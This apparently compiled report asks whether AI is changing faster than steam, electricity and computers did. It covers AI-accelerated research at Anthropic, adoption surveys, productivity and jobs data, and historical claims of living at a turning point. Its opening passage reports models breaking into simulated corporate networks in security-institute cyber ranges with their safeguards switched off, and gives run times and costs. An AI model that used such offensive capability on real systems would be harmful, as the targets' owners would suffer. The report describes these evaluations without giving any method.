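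The institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into this range in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

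GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute that ran the test had switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. It is better evidence of how fast capabilities are growing, because the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

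### How much AI speeds up AI research

Progress could accelerate further if AI does much of the research that produces better AI. That would restore the feedback between population and ideas in Kremer's model, with computers in place of people.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's involvement on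 a scale from none to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

Claude rated its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. The jump from 1% to 26% also depends on the scale's cutoffs. If many tasks were just below the cutoff between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement could have moved them above it. The figure measures how people and AI divide the work, but not how much faster the work goes.

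METR tried to measure the speed directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

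The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could still argue for a steady pace with a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview.

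Faster progress doesn't have to come from AI, since a company can also buy more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

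If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have more than doubled the pace of researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from training compute and from algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

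Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so algorithms that improve two to three times as fast need four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and workers' impressions of their own speed are weak evidence.

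Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argues that a large rise in the amount of code a company writes does not mean an equal rise in research. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instantaneous, they can finish at most twice as many projects. They may also write code for less promising ideas because trying them takes less work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

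Controlled experiments can measure growth in AI capabilities without relying on impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two recent models rather than AI with no AI, and it covered one task with an easily measured result. Still, replacing Opus 4.6, which had been the best model available in February, produced a substantial gain.

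### Can these figures be compared with earlier technologies?

A time horizon that grows tenfold a year is hard to compare with the progress of steam or electricity, because nobody calculated time horizons for those technologies. The measure also gives strange results outside the tasks METR chose. If someone had calculated a time horizon for arithmetic in 1950, electronic computers would have raised it from nothing to months or years of human work. Computers mattered enormously, but productivity did not jump with them. A long time horizon on one kind of task is weak evidence of how much an economy can do with the technology.

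AI Impacts measured sudden jumps by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they equaled, which can be done for any technology, and required 100 years for a large jump. METR's central estimate for Anthropic amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one year. By this measure, AI capabilities have grown fast and have recently sped up, but they have not made a leap like the one nuclear weapons made in explosive power.

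Researchers also choose benchmarks in a way that tends to produce steep curves. A test is useless if every model passes it or if none will for twenty years, so designers pick tasks just beyond what current models can do, and write harder ones once models master them. If people had always charted technology this way, many decades would have seemed to show rapid progress. METR's horizon reduces this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, though METR still chooses which long tasks to add. The problem affects the early results less, because the forecasters had fixed their tests and the institute had built its range before the models succeeded.

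The kind of task matters too. Companies improve models partly through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can judge success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, so they were the kind on which this training is most effective. METR's November update included some tasks that could not be scored this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

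Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own office, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the models, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard it expects of employees. These tests show that high benchmark scores overstate what models can do in ordinary jobs. Determining whether progress in judgment is slow would require repeating the same tests over several years.

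Research effort offers a fairer comparison with the past. Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort devoted to computer chips rose nearly twentyfold over half a century. If Cotra's estimate is right, AI has multiplied the effective labour of one company's researchers about tenfold within a few years, which would be very unusual. Whether this leads to lasting acceleration depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and on whether experiments and judgment hold researchers back once AI has sped up the rest of their work.

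## Is AI spreading and changing the economy faster than earlier technologies did?

An AI system that can finish a week's work affects the economy only once people use it. Economists therefore separate three stages of a technology. *Invention* is when it first works or first goes on sale, *adoption* is when people and firms take it up, and the *economic effect* is when output, wages or jobs change noticeably. Steam and electricity took several decades to go from invention to a large economic effect. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has reached ordinary users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Nobody yet knows whether it will also raise productivity faster.

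### Eighty years for steam

Economists usually compare AI with *general-purpose technologies*. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses the term for a technology that has much room for improvement at first, and eventually has many uses and combines well with many other inventions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think AI already fits a similar description. But economists apply the label so generously that some lists include lasers and flexible manufacturing. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, doubted that history had been long enough for so many revolutions.

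James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800, British steam engines still supplied only 35,000 horsepower, compared with 120,000 from water, and steam did not match water power until 1830. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Better boilers in the 1840s made high-pressure engines worthwhile for mills, and by 1870 the cost had fallen to £8.

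Crafts estimated how much steam power added to the growth of output per worker. One part of the calculation multiplies the growth of horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew 4.3% a year, but steam engines' share of national income was only 0.1%, so this part added 0.004 percentage points a year.

The other part is the money that cheaper power saved. From 1870 to 1910, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 in constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. The table adds the two parts together and includes railways.

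| Period (Britain) | Steam engines, points a year | Railways, points a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The period when steam contributed most to economic growth began about 80 years after Watt's patent, and railways accounted for about two thirds of that contribution. These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the growth of large factories in cities. Crafts argues that those benefits also came mostly after 1850, so including them would not make steam's effect appear earlier.

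Computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in the United States from 1974 to 1990, more than steam contributed even at its peak. Yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of computers so soon.

### Forty years for electricity

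Solow's remark led Paul David to look for a precedent. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he compared the computer with the electric generator, which had also seemed to do little for productivity at first. He attributed much of that delay, which lasted almost four decades, to the way owners had built their factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery, according to Devine (1983). Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes David's explanation that it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked.

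The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafts, and engineers could alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright report that electricity's share of power in American factories rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew more than 5% a year in that decade, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

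Electric motors were only part of the cause. Power had become much cheaper after 1914, as large regional utilities replaced generators in individual factories. The First World War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years before. Higher wages gave employers a new reason to get more out of each worker just as electricity provided a way to do it. If wages had stayed low, the forty-year delay might have been longer.

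### Have the delays become shorter?

Two famous cases could be unrepresentative. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred each country's adoption date from the shape of its usage curve. Use of a technology tends to rise steeply just after it arrives and more gently later, so a curve that is already rising gently when the records begin suggests early adoption. They estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Their estimates for other countries are 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

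The average delay between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it was 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010. The delay shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. If AI spread faster than any earlier technology, that would therefore fit the trend of the last two centuries and would not by itself show a break from it.

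The measured trend probably exaggerates how much delays have shortened, because researchers date inventions inconsistently. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found average delays of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. They date solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954, which gives a delay of 56 years, but date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, after years of development. They date the internet from 1983, although its forerunner, ARPANET, began operating in 1969. Using the earlier date would raise the internet's delay from 6 years to 20.

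Recent delays also look shorter than they are because data that end in 2023 can't include a fifty-year delay for something invented in 2009, and recent technologies that failed to spread are seldom included in such studies. But some of the shortening must be real, because the personal computer has been around for half a century, long enough for long delays to appear in the data, and its average delay is less than a third of electricity's.

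### How quickly people took up generative AI

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run the most useful surveys for comparing AI with earlier technologies. They ask Americans aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI and compare the answers with older surveys about computers and the internet. By August 2024, nearly 40% had used generative AI (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three.

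They count from the first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT in late 2022 for generative AI and IBM's 1981 model for the personal computer. Other starting points change the gap. Fink and colleagues date the personal computer from 1973, so it would have taken 11 years to reach 20%. Counting generative AI from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 gives it five years to reach 40%, which is still faster. Counting from the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s would give AI about seventy years, making it slower than the earlier technologies.

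Earlier technologies also made AI easier to adopt, which partly explains why it spread so fast. In 1984, most people who wanted to use a computer at home first had to buy one. Most people who tried ChatGPT already had an internet connection and a suitable phone or computer, and the basic version was free.

The gap between how fast AI and the personal computer spread is smaller at work than in the whole population. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the published study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, finds that AI spread faster at work than the personal computer had. An earlier working paper by the same economists found only that it had spread as fast. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week was 27% in the published study and 23% in the working paper, so a difference of a few percentage points can change the conclusion.

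Counting only regular users makes adoption look much smaller. In late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but only 10% of workers used it every workday, and workers used it during 1% to 7% of all working hours. Overall use had reached 62% by May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. About a quarter of those users, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed, said they used it daily.

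Figures for firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, based on a Census Bureau survey. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, taken at almost the same time, in which 69% of businesses said they used AI. The surveys differ in the firms they cover and the questions they include, and a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot might answer yes or no when asked whether it uses AI.

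Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, offer a better measure of depth. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they used AI for. In surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, four out of five occupations had more than 20% of their workers using AI. But no single task had more than 70% of the people who did it using AI for it, and for most tasks the share was below 20%.

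People who do nearly the same work differ greatly in whether they use AI. Clerical workers used it less than forecasts based on their tasks predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with more freedom in their jobs used it more than predicted. People with more experience of AI used it for a wider range of tasks, which suggests that workers will find more uses for it as they gain experience. Most workplaces seem to be at the stage with AI that factories were at with electricity when they used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

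### The building boom and the productivity gain

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Spending on data centres adds to output for as long as companies keep building them. AI can also help people produce more per hour, and that gain remains after construction stops. Only the productivity gain would show that AI is changing how the economy works.

American spending on data centres and their equipment is already about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that the total will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than the American railway, highway and telecommunications booms took.

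Over eight years, that would add up to 29% of one year's GDP. By Crafts's figures, Britain's railways were worth 30% of GDP in 1855, twenty-five years after the first major line opened. The comparison is rough because the AI figure is a forecast of total spending, while the railway figure is the value of the railways that existed then. Rails also last for decades, while companies replace computer chips after several years.

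The boom has nevertheless added little to American output, because American companies import most of the equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Higher share prices also make shareholders more willing to spend, and including this raises the estimates to about 0.6% and 0.3 points.

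The model also allows for higher interest rates, which hold back other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because economists estimated it from calm periods. The true effect could be larger, but it would still come from demand. If the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, because the model treats a boom and its reversal in much the same way.

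Furman left productivity out of these estimates. He thinks AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also judge the effect small so far, and attribute most of the recent improvement in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas disagrees and sees the first AI gains in figures that statisticians revised upwards in early 2026. Because those figures change often, it seems safer to assume that the effect is still small.

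Workers' estimates suggest that a noticeable gain is possible. In surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the time people said AI saved them came to 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024. If they had turned all of that time into extra output, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4% in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, or 0.7 points a year, which is nearly twice steam's contribution at its peak. However, people are poor judges of their own speed, and someone who finishes a report early may take a longer break. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for that date than to an estimate of the actual gain.

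### Jobs

Studies have found that AI has had small effects on employment overall, with a possible exception for young workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

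A struggling company might cut many kinds of jobs at once, so the three economists compared occupations within the same firm. This rules out troubles that affect a whole firm equally, but not a change that hit junior programmers in particular, such as the end of technology companies' pandemic hiring spree.

In a 2025 paper, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The Danish and American results are compatible, because a firm can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of its current staff. But the Danish surveys ended in 2024, before companies had AI systems that could carry out long tasks on their own.

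Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their review in June 2026, came to much the same view. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the change to come later.

### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation for why productivity can stagnate or even fall while a powerful technology spreads. Firms must first redesign their work, retrain people and organise their data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but mostly don't count the result as output.

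Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it assigns five of them to redesign the work around AI. Output drops to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm is building something valuable. If the new methods later let all 100 workers make 115 units, measured productivity jumps by 21%, which overstates the true gain of 15%. On a chart, the dip and rise form a J. American factories before and after 1920 fit this pattern well.

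The theory is convenient for people who believe in AI, because they can read weak productivity as a sign of future success. It is useful only if some result could count against it. If firms used AI for years while spending little on training or redesign, hidden investment could not explain disappointing productivity figures. If the theory is right, firms that reorganised early should also eventually become more productive than similar firms that did not. If they were still no more productive after about ten years, the simplest conclusion would be that AI helps less than people thought.

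Current data fit several explanations. In a survey by two regional Federal Reserve banks, executives said that AI had made their firms more productive, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains lagged behind the gains they reported. This could be because firms haven't finished reorganising, or because executives overestimate the benefits. American output per hour has grown at about its long-run average since 2019, so national figures don't show an obvious productivity dip.

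Brynjolfsson thinks the rising part of the J-curve has already begun. Ma (2026) reported in February, in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, that Brynjolfsson saw a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. One good year doesn't establish a trend, so we will need several more years of data to tell whether he is right.

### AI at the age of four

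The table sets AI beside three earlier technologies. The measures of wide use differ, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

| Technology | Start | Wide use | Clear rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1769 | 1830: as much power as water | 1850–1870 |
| Electricity (US factories) | 1882 | 1919: half of factory power | 1920s |
| Personal computer (US) | 1981 | 1984: 20% of adults | 1996–2004 |
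| Generative AI (US) | 2022 | 2024: 40% of adults | none clear by late 2026 |

AI has reached users faster than the other three technologies did, and is probably ahead in attracting investment. It has no clear lead in how deeply people use it at work, where the personal computer was close behind. AI has yet to show a large effect on productivity, but none of the other three had clearly affected national productivity after four years either, so this doesn't mean AI is slow. The personal computer took about fifteen years to have a clear effect, so AI would be faster if it produced an unmistakable rise in productivity before 2037.

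## How often have people believed that they lived at a turning point?

People have claimed to live at a turning point for more than two thousand years, and some of them were right. People make such claims long before productivity statistics could confirm them, and many already say that AI has begun a new age. A common reply is that every generation thinks its own time decisive, but many thoughtful people in those same centuries believed that nothing fundamental was changing.

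### Chances that would not come again

Soon after 247 BC, an official named Li Si urged the king of Qin, one of seven rival Chinese states, to conquer the other six. In *Li Ssu*, a translation of his ancient biography, he calls this the only such opportunity in ten thousand generations and warns that the other states will unite if the king delays. "Ten thousand" was a conventional way of saying "very many". Ten thousand actual generations would be about 250,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

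The king agreed. His agents bribed important men at the rival courts and stabbed those who refused, and his armies followed. In 221 BC he became the First Emperor of a united China. The second emperor had Li Si cut in half in a marketplace in 208 BC, and the dynasty fell soon after, having lasted only about fifteen years. But later dynasties kept the ideal of a single empire for some two thousand years.

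MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes Li Si as an example of how people overrate the events of their own time. The example is odd because few political claims have held up so well. Li Si did exaggerate how rare the chance to unite China was, since later rulers reunited it several times after it had split up. He also had a personal reason to call the moment urgent, because he had left his home state to look for a better position. He had told his teacher that this was the season for travelling advisers.

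John Adams, later the second American president, thought that his generation had a similar chance. In *A defence of the constitutions of government of the United States*, in January 1787, he predicted that the new American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, so it was vital to begin them well. He could find perhaps three discoveries in free government since the legendary Spartan lawgiver Lycurgus: elected representatives, the separation of powers, and a legislature with three balanced branches. On this argument, knowledge of government had not advanced for most of two or three thousand years, so a generation free to apply all three was in a rare position. Adams added in *John Adams predicts a glorious future for America under the new Constitution* that his generation's choices would influence, and perhaps decide, whether millions of people not yet born lived in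 liberty or servitude.

Despite that title, Adams was defending the constitutions of the separate states, since the convention that drafted the federal one did not meet until May. Massachusetts still uses the constitution he largely wrote in 1780, while several other states replaced theirs within a few years. It is too early, after almost 240 years, to judge his claim about "thousands" of years, but he was right that decisions made in the 1780s would shape the lives of millions. As late as 1815, he told Thomas Jefferson in a letter that the Claremont Review of Books quotes that the eighteenth century had been the most honourable to human nature so far.

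### Dates worked out in advance

Broad claims about a new age are hard to refute, but some people have named a date. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated one from a passage in the Book of Daniel about 2,300 days until the cleansing of a sanctuary. He took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean the return of Christ. Counting from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about Jerusalem, he arrived at about 1843. When that year had passed, his followers settled on 22 October 1844.

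Tens of thousands of Americans waited for that day, which Adventists now call the Great Disappointment. The prediction failed, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

The historian Henry Adams based his forecast on coal. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he estimated that the useful power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900, a 64-fold increase. Engines had come to get three or four times as much power from each ton, so the tonnage must have grown about 16- to 21-fold, doubling roughly every 14 or 15 years. Adams checked his rate against the power of ocean steamships, which reached 30,000 horsepower in 1905. Halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

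A doubling every ten years is steady exponential growth, so the growth rate rose only if power had doubled more slowly before 1800. Adams was guessing about that period. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and admitted that other formulas would work equally well. He still predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have given the world about 1,000 times as much power by then. Energy use grew about tenfold during the twentieth century, and gains in machine efficiency fall far short of making up the difference.

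Adams was not the only person around 1900 to feel that history was speeding up. *A Hundred Years Hence*, a book from the same period, called the pace of nineteenth-century progress more remarkable than any of the century's inventions, and said that progress had accelerated extraordinarily since about 1880. In the American statistics, however, productivity growth did not clearly speed up until the 1920s.

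In a 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams tried to calculate exact dates. He supposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about 17½ years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase another four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

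Both dates have passed, like von Foerster's date for infinite population. Adams's rule could not have worked anyway, because its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so calculating in months would end the electric phase in 1905, while calculating in decades would end it in about 1955.

Adams was more accurate in expecting physics to release enormous forces. He remarked that bombs would double in power every ten years if progress continued at the same pace. In 1945, a radio commentator described the atomic bomb as 2,000 times as powerful as any bomb before it, an increase that would have taken about 110 years at Adams's rate.

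### August 1945

*By the Bomb's Early Light* (Boyer, 1985) collects the first American reactions to the destruction of Hiroshima. John Haynes Holmes, a New York minister, felt that the final crisis in human history had come. The commentator H. V. Kaltenborn told listeners the evening the news broke that enemies might soon turn such a weapon on the United States. The next day, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch wrote that science might have left a ruined earth to the ants. Boyer notes that historians usually see fundamental changes more clearly than the people living through them, but that Americans recognised this one almost at once.

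Four days after Japan surrendered, Cousins (1945) announced in an editorial, *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, that a new age had begun with the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. He predicted that other countries would soon have the atomic bomb, since no power had ever kept a new weapon to itself. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. He also expected people to spend no more than half of each week earning a living, which has not happened. Humanity has so far survived for 81 years without the world government he thought it needed to survive.

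In *What Hath Man Wrought!*, Lawrence (1945) wrote that the atomic bomb "reduces war to an absurdity". Wars continued, although countries with nuclear weapons have mostly avoided fighting one another directly. *Time* magazine compared the Atomic Age to a room whose door had locked behind mankind. This comparison has held up better, because no country can erase the others' knowledge of how to build the bomb.

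These writers were right that warfare had passed a turning point. Whether they were right about the danger is harder to say, because the risk of nuclear war could have been substantial even though none has happened since 1945. If the chance had been 0.5% every year, the world would still have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years.

### Too much change, or no more of it

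In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that change had become too fast for people to cope with. He divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. By his count, people had spent some 650 of these in caves and had been able to write for only the last 70. Most everyday goods had appeared in the 800th lifetime, the current one.

Toffler was right that many people would struggle with too much information. But American productivity growth began to slow at about the time *Future Shock* appeared. He also described a society in which people were constantly on the move, but the share of Americans who change homes each year has fallen from nearly a fifth around 1970 to less than a tenth now.

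The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in his summer 1989 essay *The End of History?* that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, because no rival ideology could still claim to offer something better for everyone. Many readers thought he meant that important events would stop, but he did not claim that. On his view, the last great turning point was nearly complete, and he ended the essay worried that centuries of boredom would follow.

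The Berlin Wall fell a few months later, and many countries became democracies in the 1990s. Then the organisation Freedom House recorded a worldwide decline in freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. Fukuyama can fairly reply that having fewer free countries does not produce a better ideal of government, but then hardly any event could prove him wrong.

Jack Clark's predictions are easier to test because many of them have dates. In May 2026 he gave a lecture in Oxford, printed in *Import AI 458* (2026), about how to cope with "living through the singularity". He expected an unprecedented economic boom. He thought everything that used to take ten years might take one if AI systems began to improve themselves.

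| Date | What Clark predicted |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is highly relevant to advances in biology and potentially to the spread of biological weapons |
| April 2027 | People and an AI system together make a discovery that later wins a Nobel prize |
| November 2027 | Companies run by AI earn tens of millions of dollars |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots do useful work alongside tradespeople |
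| December 2028 | AI systems design their own successors without human help |

The first date has passed, but "highly relevant" is too vague to score. The Nobel prediction may take twenty years to check, because the prizes now come so late. The other three should be much easier to judge. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark benefits if people believe him, although he also said that a coordinated slowdown would probably be good.

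### People who expected nothing new

Many people did not think their own time was decisive. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote in the 170s that anyone who had reached forty with some understanding had seen everything that had ever happened or would happen. He was then fighting long wars on the Danube, and a plague was killing a large part of his empire's population. The Greek poet Hesiod described a decline from a golden age to an iron one, and Hindu tradition places the present in the last and worst age of a cycle that will begin again.

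In 213 BC, a scholar at the First Emperor's court objected that nothing had ever lasted if it ignored the example of antiquity. Li Si responded by proposing to confiscate the old books so that people could not use the past to criticise the present. The dynasty fell within seven years, as the scholar's objection suggested it would, but the imperial system that Li Si defended outlasted it.

One person could also hold both views. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued in 1377 that dynasties rise and decay in a regular cycle of about three generations. Yet he wrote that after the Black Death, which had killed his parents, it was as if the whole world had been created anew.

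Even in the industrial age, many educated people expected change to slow down. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Henry Adams recalls that two generations, including John Stuart Mill, had expected a stationary period to follow the burst of new power. He complained that men who were elderly in the 1840s had died happy in that belief.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued that the sense of living in accelerating history is fairly new and emerged between about 1750 and 1850. Before then, most people expected their children to live much as their grandparents had, so past experience was a good guide to the future. Afterwards, people increasingly expected the future to differ from what they had experienced. Koselleck traced this shift through changes in the meanings of words. "Revolution", for example, had suggested a return to an earlier state, like the circling of a planet, but came to mean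 a break with the past.

If Koselleck is right, only about ten generations have had this feeling, not every generation. But his evidence comes mostly from educated Europeans, above all Germans, so we can infer little from it about anyone else. Li Si and Miller's followers are consistent with his account, because Li Si saw a rare political opportunity and Miller expected God to end history, and neither needed to believe that ordinary social change was speeding up.

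The sociologist Hartmut Rosa extended Koselleck's account to the present in *Social Acceleration* (2005). He argues that major social changes once took several generations, later took about one, and now happen several times within a single life. For example, a son used to inherit his father's occupation, later he chose his own, and now he may have to change it repeatedly.

Rosa also explains why faster technology can leave people more rushed. Suppose an email takes half as long to write as a letter, but people write four times as many emails as they once wrote letters. They then spend twice as much time on correspondence. This could be why life seems to be speeding up even in decades of slow productivity growth. It also means that a feeling of acceleration is poor evidence about the rate of technical progress.

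The literary critic Frank Kermode thought the sense of crisis was much older. In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), he argued that people are born and die in the middle of history but can make sense of their lives only as part of a story with a beginning and an end, so they imagine an ending and place themselves near it. When a predicted date passes, they revise the calculation, as Miller's followers did. Kermode denied that fear of nuclear bombs was any more genuine than medieval fear of armies in the sky.

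Kermode's theory plausibly describes the fear, but a bomb can destroy a city whether or not people are afraid of it. The theory also fits Christian literature, which has a built-in ending, better than it fits Marcus Aurelius. Neither literature nor philosophy supports the claim that everyone has always felt that their own time was especially important.

### What surveys find

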